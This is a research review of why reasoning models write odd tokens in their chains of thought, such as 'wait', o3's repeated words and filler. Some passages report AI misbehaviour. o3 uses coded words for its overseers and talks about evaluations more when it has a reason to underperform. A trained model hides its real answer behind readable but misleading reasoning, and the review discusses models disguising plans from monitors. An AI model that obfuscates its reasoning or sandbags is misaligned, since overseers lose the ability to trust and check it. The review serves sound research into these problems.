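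This scoring can also misassign credit, because the original and its copy share the reasoning that solved the problem, and the original's lower score would penalise that reasoning. The researchers therefore left the shared part out of the original's update. When they removed this safeguard, the reasoning before the answer shrank more than in any other version they tested, and accuracy later fell. This suggests that misplaced penalties can change what a model writes, at least when they repeatedly apply to the same kind of text.

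They tested the method on three models that already wrote long chains of thought. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Rollout editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 (71.8%) | 16,739 (71.5%) | 17,051 (70.5%) | 12,545 (72.3%) |
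| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 (63.6%) | 13,365 (63.2%) | 13,030 (62.6%) | 10,572 (63.9%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 (80.8%) | 13,238 (78.7%) | 13,710 (79.1%) | 10,979 (79.8%) |

Editing shortened the model's thinking by 22% to 28% with little change in accuracy. On a selection of competition problems, most of the reduction was in the thinking that followed the correct answer. The comparison somewhat favors editing, because the researchers stopped the editing runs once the model's thinking was short enough, while most of the other runs lasted a fixed 100 steps.

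The results show that these models could do without much of their checking, but not that accidental credit caused the extra checking. The new scores reward stopping early, so they would discourage extra checking whatever its cause. Ordinary GRPO also made all three models' thinking slightly shorter. If uniform credit reliably caused useless text to accumulate, we would expect their thinking to get longer.

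### Gibberish in Meta's coding model

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its Code World Model, briefly describes an observation close to the spandrel account. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, but it can increase later, when "some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". This happens especially in software engineering tasks, where the model works as an agent for up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens.

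Meta's researchers responded with a filter. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, numbered roughly from common to rare. The filter discarded any rollout containing a token numbered above 100,000 that the model had given a probability below about one in a million. This stopped gibberish from increasing.

The filter discards both failed and successful rollouts, so it removes both penalties and rewards for gibberish. If the penalties had outweighed the rewards, removing both should have made gibberish more common. Instead, the filter stopped the increase, which suggests that the rollouts it discarded were, by that stage, reinforcing gibberish overall.

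*CWM* used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or standard deviation, so neither division can have caused the gibberish. Its clipping limits, 25% upwards and 20% downwards, were equally far away on a logarithmic scale, so clipping no longer interrupted a rare token's rises sooner than its falls. Training included no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The software often split the rollouts for one prompt across separate updates, which Cheng and colleagues later argued weakens the cancellation between correct and wrong rollouts. Meta's researchers saw no problem from the splitting, even when it affected more than half the groups, but they don't discuss whether it contributed to the gibberish.

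The report includes no rates or samples, and the explanation is an interpretation that its researchers did not test separately. Gibberish that lowers the reward on average could spread by accident only if chance successes outweighed that disadvantage for a while. This is possible when rollouts are very long and successes are few, but nobody has published the training records that would show it.

*CWM* also describes a more ordinary kind of useless text. To prepare the model for software tasks, the researchers trained early versions with reinforcement learning and used their best rollouts as examples for the next version. They chose rollouts that passed all the hidden tests without any tool errors, partly because the models still tended to make editing mistakes after reinforcement learning. An outcome reward doesn't penalize a mistake that the model repairs before the tests run. This supports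 Biddulph's point that useless text can persist, though it doesn't show such text becoming more common.

### "Wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The rise of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was one of the first vocabulary changes that a developer reported from large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO directly from a base model, without first showing it examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the count of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

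The best-known sample from the run includes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", after which the model rechecks its algebra. One "wait" would have been enough, so the other two look like the kind of stumble 1a3orn has in mind. But the published figures are counts, which may have risen partly because responses grew longer throughout the run. Response length also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum, and "wait" spiked at around the same time.

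Liu and colleagues ran the base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha". They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but that reflection wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for the origin of "wait" in a much larger set of models. In 18 of them, developers had applied reinforcement learning to base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it when developers fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning.

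We would expect this of a rare word, given the averaging argument. It is weaker evidence about rare words in general, since accidental credit could favour a different word in each run. Kou and colleagues checked other ways to open a reflection, such as "hmm" and "hold on", and found that none had replaced "wait", but they didn't search for every word that might have spread.

They also planted the word by fine-tuning a small mathematics model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", until it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO training, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word didn't appear once in more than three million tokens. Many of the early responses had hit the length limit, which might have pushed the model to drop extra words, but "wait" also disappeared almost completely in a second run with a much higher limit.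 Many successful rollouts early in training must have contained the word, but the credit it got from them wasn't enough to keep the model using it.

### When "wait" becomes "wait, wait"

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model had picked up "wait" from its later training data and used it about 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 17.0, then fell to 12.4 by the end. The model also often dropped the comma after "wait", and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1.

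The model also began to repeat "wait" more often. In the base model, about 12% of the uses of "wait" continued a chain such as "wait, wait", and by the end of training about 21% did. Because "wait" also became more common overall, repeated uses rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.6 per 1,000 tokens.

The rise from 12% to 21% is more informative than the rise in the total, because it approximates the chance of another "wait" given that the model has just written one. Under the averaging argument, that chance should not change systematically if the second "wait" does nothing useful. The second "wait" may have been somewhat useful, or its probability may have risen through coupling with useful uses of the word. The rise could also be random drift, since the series comes from a single training run.

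The change in how often the model wrote "wait" depended on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, "wait" became slightly less common. At the same stage of the released run, it was 1.58 times as common as in the base model. They don't identify which part of the recipe was responsible.

Overall, the word "wait" probably served a purpose. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some of which contained a deliberate arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After an error, the rate rose from 47.1% in the base model to 73.7% at the end of training. After correct steps, it rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. The model used the word more often in both cases, but it also got better at using it after mistakes.

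### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek attributed this to the base model, which had learned from text in both languages. When training the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language.

DeepSeek measured the effect of this reward by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower. The lower programming scores are only weak evidence that mixing languages helped the model, because adding any second goal can slightly hurt performance on the first.

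*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a more orderly change in models trained to translate. They began by reasoning in English, but by step 1,600 they were reasoning in the target language, such as Japanese or Chinese, although the training did not directly supervise the language of the reasoning. Accidental credit alone would not explain why they switched to the target language. The rewarded translations were in that language, so reinforcing them may have made it more likely in the reasoning too, through shared parameters.

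### o3's repeated words

The chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 contain runs of words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", and these runs inspired much of the discussion of spandrels. In a forum debate, 1a3orn first suggested that the published samples were heavily selected for weirdness. Another participant cited counts from a test of graduate-level science questions, in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text. 1a3orn then accepted that the words were very common, but remained cautious about drawing conclusions from transcripts researchers had chosen to show.

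The timing of the repetition is a serious problem for the spandrel account. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, originally thought o3's language had degraded entirely because of reinforcement learning for capabilities. Schoen changed this view after seeing that the reasoning of checkpoints from before safety training lacked the extreme repetition of phrases like "disclaim disclaim illusions".

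If the repetition arose during safety training, credit from correct answers to mathematics or programming problems can't be its direct cause. Schoen based this conclusion on transcripts from before that stage, and notes that it doesn't show that fine-tuning on chains of thought must make reasoning less legible. Still, unless someone finds evidence to the contrary, the repetition, which is the best-known example, no longer counts as a probable spandrel.

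Some of the odd vocabulary existed before safety training. The metagaming post on OpenAI's alignment blog quotes a late checkpoint from capability training that writes "(makes illusions)" mid-sentence while discussing its reward, and another passage contains "inspect vantage of conversation". Capability training may have supplied some of the words, and a later stage may have turned them into long repetitive runs. This wouldn't require much change, because repetition tends to reinforce itself once it starts, as Xu and colleagues found in older models.

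### Words that gained a meaning

The same post shows that judging a word by its oddness can be misleading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. During o3's capability training, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model explicitly said the test was an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

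The researchers had to read many transcripts to spot the words that came to mean outside oversight, such as "watchers" and "aggregator". The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. A reader who saw one of these words in isolation could easily have mistaken it for noise.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran two versions of a test, telling the model in one that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below it would. Remarks about being evaluated increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to underperform.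 This difference is hard to explain if the remarks were only a verbal habit.

These results concern words that took part in reasoning about oversight. They don't show that "disclaim" or "overshadow" had a hidden meaning too.

### What the participants disagree about

Schoen, 1a3orn and the blogger nostalgebrist have argued at length about what can be learned from o3. According to nostalgebrist, Schoen agrees that the loops are probably useless and that reinforcement learning for capabilities did not cause them. The two disagree about whether such training makes a model's language drift away from ordinary English unless developers intervene.

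Schoen thinks that words gradually change their meanings during training, much as a person's private notes become hard for others to read. Schoen cites o3, R1-Zero and a remark in *CWM*, and argues that when a lab's models reason in clear English, we should suspect that the lab trained the chain of thought to look that way, either directly or through examples from earlier models.

1a3orn expects the strangeness in chains of thought to fade, because it seems to result from a flawed training process, and a better process would produce clearer and more effective reasoning. 1a3orn also thinks that the style of a chain of thought comes largely from the text a model sees before reinforcement learning. Later OpenAI models may resemble o3 because they learned from its outputs. After reading hundreds of chains of thought from open models, 1a3orn found that most of the apparent oddities looked like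 human shorthand, and one looked like a Chinese typing error that a person using a phonetic keyboard might make.

nostalgebrist thinks the main fact to explain is that o3 is so much stranger than other developers' models, including more capable ones. This was true of o3 even before safety training, and even compared with R1-Zero. nostalgebrist accepts the remark in *CWM* as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but doesn't see how it explains the difference between labs. A model with a good starting point before reinforcement learning might stay legible without direct pressure on its reasoning.

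nostalgebrist also objects that Schoen's position is hard to test. Illegible reasoning counts in its favour, while legible reasoning counts as a sign of hidden intervention. In o3's case, moreover, the one intervention that outsiders know about seems to have made the reasoning less legible. Schoen replies that the others are just as reluctant to update, and that calling the strangeness a fixable flaw doesn't change the fact that it happened.

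The objection about testability is fair for closed models, since outsiders rarely know how a developer trained the chain of thought. But Schoen's evidence about the timing of o3's loops doesn't depend on the wider theory.

### Later OpenAI models

A more recent oddity is the use of non-Latin scripts. According to OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in these scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. That is about 55 tokens in a 10,000-token chain of thought, instead of one or two.

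Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones. They had meaning in those cases, but the choice of language may still have made no difference to the reasoning. If a Chinese word and its English equivalent work equally well, the average update doesn't push the model towards either, and their relative probabilities can drift. The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The loops might encourage the switching, or another problem might cause both. The figures come from a near-final model, so they can't show whether the switching increased during reinforcement learning or came from earlier training data.

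OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "Verbalized Metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Developers have more reason to monitor this than to count meaningless repetitions, because it could affect how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. But measuring reasoning about grading doesn't show whether meaningless words are becoming more common.

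## What else could the odd tokens be doing?

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange chains of thought, including accidental credit, and sorts them by whether the odd text is useful to the model and whether it counts as thought. Under most proposed explanations the text is both, while under the spandrel account it is neither. Each cause should leave different traces in a model's output and training record.

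### A more efficient language

Training might push a model towards new ways of using words because they help it solve problems better or in fewer tokens. 1a3orn imagines this starting with a few words in slightly unusual senses and continuing until outsiders can't follow the text at all. The best evidence is o3's growing use of "watchers" and similar words for whatever might be grading it. Developers can also produce something like this on purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, trained models to reason in special tokens that belong to no human language.

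If the model uses the odd words to reason, removing them should hurt its performance a great deal. 1a3orn adds that their frequencies should roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages in which a few words are very common and frequency falls steadily with rank. Random typing produces a similar curve, so a match would prove little, but a mismatch would be evidence against the idea that the words form a new language.

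A language that evolved for efficiency should save tokens. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn checked this with DeepSeek-V3.2, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's reasoning grew terser as it went on, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening "Dog" to "Dg". But "Dg" is two tokens while "Dog" is one, and one passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. This fits 1a3orn's view that the shorthand comes from human notes.

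o3's odd words look even less economical. When a user asked o3 to work out what a string of them meant, it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. In one test for deliberate underperformance, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the same four-word phrase. A word that is so easy to predict from its neighbours can't add much information.

### Filler that breaks a rut

A model's recent text strongly influences what it writes next, so a model that has been trying one approach tends to keep trying it. 1a3orn suggests that a stretch of nonsense could push the old approach far enough back in the context for a new one to emerge. This *context refresh* would be useful even if the nonsense carried no reasoning. If it raised the chance of success, training would reinforce it on average, without relying on chance.

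The evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one published transcript, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", tells itself to step back and returns to the question. 1a3orn predicts that such filler will come in large chunks, and that removing it would lead the model to try fewer different approaches. This would reduce performance somewhat, or at least reduce *pass@k* (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds).

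1a3orn also expects less filler from models that use tools, since a tool call is another way to interrupt a repetitive line of thought. Meta's experience with its coding model suggests otherwise, because gibberish grew especially in software tasks where the model had tools. But those rollouts were also very long, which could have produced more gibberish for other reasons. Xu and colleagues also found that repetition tends to reinforce itself, so repeating a word is an odd way to interrupt repetitive thinking. Researchers could test the idea by restarting a rollout just before a loop and just after it. If the loop helps the model break out of repetitive thinking, the model should be more likely to try something new when restarted after it.

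### Hiding from human readers

A model might write strangely so that people reading its chain of thought can't tell what it is planning. 1a3orn finds this unlikely unless training responds to what the chain of thought contains. Otherwise, a readable plan and a disguised one get the same reward.

Training sometimes does respond to the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that scored outputs could see the chains of thought during part of recent OpenAI models' training, and Anthropic made a similar mistake. A forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, suggests that o3's strange reasoning may have formed under this kind of pressure. It cites OpenAI's experiments in which models learned to cheat without mentioning it, but has no direct evidence about how OpenAI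 trained o3.

The frequencies of the odd words are evidence against deliberate hiding. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as in normal text, but only 6,943 times as common on alignment tests. A model with something to hide should disguise its reasoning more on the alignment tests, where people are more likely to be checking it. 1a3orn notes that o3 might instead use the words everywhere so that they never reveal when it is hiding something. The frequencies also don't rule out that past pressure against readable reasoning could have left a general habit that o3 now follows whether or not it has anything to hide.

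Hidden signals can also look like ordinary text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, rewarded the open model Qwen3-235B for correct answers and penalised it when its reasoning would have led a base model to the same answer. The model learned to write reasoning in readable English that stated the right answer early, followed it with "wait" or "however", and then argued for a wrong conclusion. The base model followed the argument to that conclusion, while the trained model used the cue word to recover its first answer.

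### Drift without a purpose

An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so the language of the reasoning can change freely. 1a3orn compares this to people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would probably change even if the new version suited their lives no better.

Drift of this kind differs from accidental credit because the words still mean something, so deleting them would hurt performance. The new words are no better than the old ones, however, so translating them back into plain English should not reduce performance, as it would if they formed a more efficient language. The changes in o3's vocabulary fit either drift or efficiency, since a shift in a word's meaning doesn't show whether the new meaning helps. 1a3orn doubts that drift explains everything because, as far as 1a3orn knows, penalising non-human language does reduce performance a little. DeepSeek's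 experiment with a language reward is only weak evidence of that reduction.

Random drift should also take different directions in different training runs. OpenAI reports that more recent runs increased how much models reason about grading and oversight, as o3's did. Chance alone is unlikely to produce the same change repeatedly, though the particular words could still be arbitrary. Comparing the words themselves is difficult because the available models aren't independent. GPT-5 uses "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" as o3 did, but it may have learned them from o3's outputs. Schoen and colleagues didn't find this vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, so outside researchers have no obvious model in which to study it.

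### Two habits at once

1a3orn's last explanation is that a model learns two habits that work well separately but produce nonsense when a prompt triggers both. Similarly, a distracted person at breakfast might put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. People can keep this kind of mix-up out of what they say, but a model's can only appear in its tokens.

o3's worst repetitions seem to date from safety training, which taught the model new ways of reasoning on top of those it already had. This gives the explanation some support. But 1a3orn expects such conflicts on unusual questions, such as those that combine two difficult subjects, because the model has practiced settling the common conflicts. The odd words are frequent on standard science questions, which is evidence against this explanation. 1a3orn also wouldn't expect this cause alone to make the words much more frequent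 over the course of training.

### How empty tokens could add computation

Meaningless tokens might also help by letting the model do more computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed at that position and at earlier ones.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and we put 100 dots between a question and its answer. Running the dots through the model adds 6,000 layer computations, and the answer can draw on their results. But these computations can run in parallel. Each input is a dot regardless of what the model has computed so far, so no chain of dependent steps is longer than 60.

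A token that the model chooses is different, because the choice carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A hundred chosen tokens therefore allow up to 6,000 sequential steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carriers of state between otherwise separate cycles of computation, and argues that this role need not match what the tokens mean in English.

The difference limits what dots can do. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of 1s. An idealised transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to N if it writes out its reasoning, but a number that grows faster than any fixed power of N if it can only write dots. A model that repeats "disclaim" thirty times is closer to using dots, since repeating one word records almost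 nothing.

### From dots to frontier models

Filler tokens gave little benefit in early experiments. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's reasoning with full stops and saw no gain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after special training on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel.

Larger models have since acquired the ability without being trained for it. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models that had to answer immediately, with or without filler after the question. The fillers included dots, counting and the alphabet. These are the accuracies without filler and with the best filler reported:

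| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two facts and add them, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

On the two-fact problems, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number from the model's internal state at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. To check that the model used this information, they took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal state at the filler positions from one problem into the other. With 100 dots, the model switched to the other problem's answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore contributed to the model's answers, even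 though someone reading the output would see no sign of this.

The results don't transfer easily to o3's odd words. Brauer and colleagues compared filler against no reasoning at all, whereas a model with a 10,000-token chain of thought already has plenty of positions to compute in, and thirty repeated words would add only 0.3% more. The gains also levelled off and then declined at very long filler lengths, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. A run of one repeated word could still work like a row of dots, but a jumble such as "vantage illusions parted" looks more like the scrambled sequences.

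### A preference with almost no benefit

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the benefit of filler depended on its type, the model and the task. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, but had no significant effect on GLM-5. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from drawing on the question, so some of the benefit can't have come from working on the problem. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

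Their training experiment is more relevant to spandrels. They showed Qwen3-235B examples with many kinds of filler, let it write its own, and trained it with reinforcement learning. On multiplication, the model converged on lists of colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet within about 30 steps. Yet writing filler improved pass@8 by only 1.07 percentage points over answering without it, and training produced no lasting advantage from filler at test time.

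A model can thus develop a strong preference for certain words that brings almost no benefit. But direct spurious credit didn't cause this preference, because the researchers computed advantages only for the answer tokens. The filler's probability changed only because training on the answers changed parameters that the two share. Those changes in probability could reflect small differences in usefulness, chance, or both.

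The training improved pass@8 but barely changed accuracy on a single attempt, which suggests filler made the model's answers more varied. This is close to what context refresh predicts. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model may explore several candidate answers while it writes filler, but they call this speculative and have no direct evidence for it.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

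Text can help even when its content has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from solutions. Others also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the A* steps for a different maze.

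With one set of training mazes, the models solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type after training on solutions alone, 79.9% with the correct steps and 83.3% with the swapped steps. With another set, using swapped steps instead of correct ones raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. A program that checked every step found that none of the searches by models trained on swapped steps were valid for the maze they were given.

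Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, using an outcome reward. On the second set of mazes, the accuracy of the model that had learned from correct steps rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. We would expect this from Biddulph's argument about vestigial reasoning.

The swapped searches were useless as reasoning about the maze, but the models that wrote them did far better than those that wrote only solutions, so meaningless text shouldn't be assumed to do nothing. The experiment doesn't show what the searches contributed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, compares reasoning tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying in the same article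 that the company's model reasons "like a human would". Experiments on small models trained only on mazes can't settle that dispute. These models also learned the irrelevant text from examples, so we can learn little from them about how a model might come to write such text without examples.

### A slight dependence

Jozdien thinks the model depends slightly on tokens that carry none of its reasoning, a position between the spandrel account and the accounts in which the tokens are useful. Schoen strongly agreed after reading a large number of o3's transcripts. Schoen later said that the long repetitions almost certainly do nothing, but that some other uses of the same words certainly do something.

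A model could come to depend on odd tokens that first became common by accident. Once they are common, training adjusts the model's other behavior to contexts that contain them. Removing them then puts the model in a situation it has rarely encountered, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Jozdien admits that this effect is hard to distinguish from the loss of something useful, but regards it as part of the argument.

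Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two questions at once, rewarded it for answering the second, and penalised it if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. It answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly, but 94.4% when the researchers deleted its reasoning about the first. Replacing that reasoning with a single random token restored the lost accuracy, so the model needed something there, regardless of what it was.

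Evidence from ordinary reasoning models is weaker. Jozdien's paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models often wrote nonsense before giving a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, the share of extremely illegible responses fell from 20.3% to zero, and accuracy rose slightly. Much of the nonsense had apparently come from a badly configured server. Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the original paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, but maintained that its results on whether models use illegible text are still of some interest.

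### o3 and its own odd words

One forum user asked o3 for a new sudoku puzzle and scattered o3's own odd words, such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions", through the request. o3 worked on the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "syntax", o3 remarked on the wording and treated it as a choice of style. The user guessed that o3's odd words act as padding that nudges its internal state in some simple direction. Another user thought the result also fitted the idea that the words were a superstition learned by accident, since a model might well ignore words that do nothing.

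The test was small and didn't replicate cleanly. When a third user reran the second prompt, o3's only comment was about wanting a "more glitchy feel". It may have commented on "glitch" because that word, unlike "disclaim", is a plausible theme for a puzzle. When tested with near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" and "visions", o3 made one brief, inaccurate comment. Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, so they may have missed remarks about the words.

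Schoen raises a more basic objection in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, in response to similar evidence that o3 can't explain its own vocabulary. OpenAI's models keep the user's messages and their own reasoning in separate channels, and a model may treat the same word differently in each. So o3 ignoring "marinade" in a prompt doesn't show that it ignores the word in its chain of thought.

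### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what we should expect if each explanation were the main cause. 1a3orn proposed several of these predictions, and the others follow from the mechanisms. Removing the odd tokens isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, because we'd expect a modest loss under three of them. Replacing the tokens with dots would help, because dots should work about as well if the tokens only supply computation, but not if the model uses the words' meanings.

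| Explanation | Effect of removal | Clustering | Dependence on difficulty | Consistency across training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental credit | Little or none | After the kinds of reasoning that happened to precede it in successes | Stronger where successes were rare | Different words in each run |
| Efficient language | Large loss | Spread through the reasoning | More where reasoning is demanding | Similar gains, perhaps with different words |
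| Context refresh | Modest loss, especially in pass@k | Large chunks between attempts | More on long problems where the model gets stuck | Filler recurs, but its wording varies |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Loss if the words carry hidden reasoning | Around plans worth hiding | Depends on being watched, not on difficulty | Appears where training penalised readable reasoning |
| Random drift | Loss, but none if translated into plain English | Spread through the reasoning | Little | Different directions in each run |
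| Conflicting habits | Little, or a gain | Where a prompt triggers both habits | More on unusual combinations of subjects | Recurs when the same kinds of training are combined |
| Extra computation | Modest loss, but little if replaced with dots | Between the question and the step that needs the result | More on problems with parts that can run in parallel | Filler recurs, but its wording varies |
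| Slight dependence | Small loss | Wherever the habit formed | Little, beyond that of the original habit | Different words, with a similar small loss |

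## What happens when the tokens are removed?

If odd tokens don't contribute to a model's success, the model should do just as well without them. Researchers can check this by making a model answer before it reasons, cutting its reasoning short, banning a word while it writes, or deleting or replacing a step afterwards. Nearly all the published tests concern ordinary reasoning, not strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions", but they show how much of its chain of thought a model can do without and how easily the results can mislead.

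### Answering without reasoning

In *Do models say what they learn*, Andy Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. The prompt told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, write a step-by-step analysis and then make a recommendation. The reward instead followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rule, but its analysis usually discussed other things.

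Biddulph predicted that the trained model no longer needed the analysis. Arditi tested this for *Vestigial reasoning in RL* by starting the model's response at the recommendation, so that it had to decide at once:

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Analysis first, as in training | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, prompt that doesn't ask for an analysis | 81.3% |

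Biddulph concluded that the analysis was mostly vestigial, and attributed the drop to unfamiliar input, since the model had never had to answer this way in training. The last row partly supports this. Changing the prompt recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 lost points, although the model wrote no analysis in either case. The new prompt was also unfamiliar, which may explain some of the remaining loss.

The scores are less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would match the rule 50% of the time if the rule approves half the applicants. A model that reliably makes the right decision in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2. Under these assumptions, k is 47% with the original prompt and 63% with the new one, so the model may have relied on its analysis fairly often.

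The model could have needed the analysis even though the analysis didn't mention the rule. Biddulph notes that a model could learn to write some indicator when the applicant is Canadian, and then rely on it when making the recommendation. Praise for the applicant's steady job could serve as this indicator. Forcing an early answer removes the indicator, so accuracy would fall.

A commenter on *Do models say what they learn* described a procedure that could help separate these explanations. The model starts analyzing two applications that differ only in the keyword the rule depends on, and the researchers swap the two analyses partway through. The commenter proposed this for training a model to ignore its analysis, but it would also work as a test. If the recommendation follows the swapped text, the model is using that text. Because the model wrote both analyses, the swapped text is at least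 the kind it normally writes.

Other versions of the loan experiment suggest how the analysis came to be reinforced. One rule approved applicants with positive net income, and another approved those with negative net income. Training tended to increase mentions of the relevant attribute if using it had initially coincided with correct decisions, and to reduce them if it had coincided with wrong ones. Under the reversed rule, a model that discussed income would usually have favoured the wrong applicants. The text was probably influencing decisions then, so its credit wasn't spurious. If it later stopped influencing them, it is a vestige rather than a spandrel.

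### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu and colleagues call the truncation score from their puzzle experiments *causal importance of reasoning*. For a chain of T tokens, it is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ ‖ p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer when the chain stops after token k, and p_T is its probability after the full chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not. In bits, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

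Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.25 for the first half of the chain, then jumps to 0.95 and stays there. The divergence is 0.42 in the first half and zero in the second, so the score is 0.21. If the same jump comes after only 5% of the chain, the score is 0.02. A very low score can therefore mean that the model's answer was fixed before the reasoning began, or that all the useful reasoning came near the start.

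Yu and colleagues favour the first reading for the 18 of 40 tasks that ended below 0.1, and their second training run supports it. They also scored *sufficiency of reasoning* by removing the answer from the chain and having another model, GPT-4o mini, solve the puzzle from the chain alone and from the chain plus the question. The chain counts as sufficient if the two answers match. The second run trained a model to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended low, this model did about as well as the one from the first run, but where either score was high, it finished 18 percentage points behind.

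Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. In a matrix manipulation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices. In a geometry task, the model wrote out slopes and line equations, and both scores rose. Across tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but not clearly with gains in causal importance (0.17).

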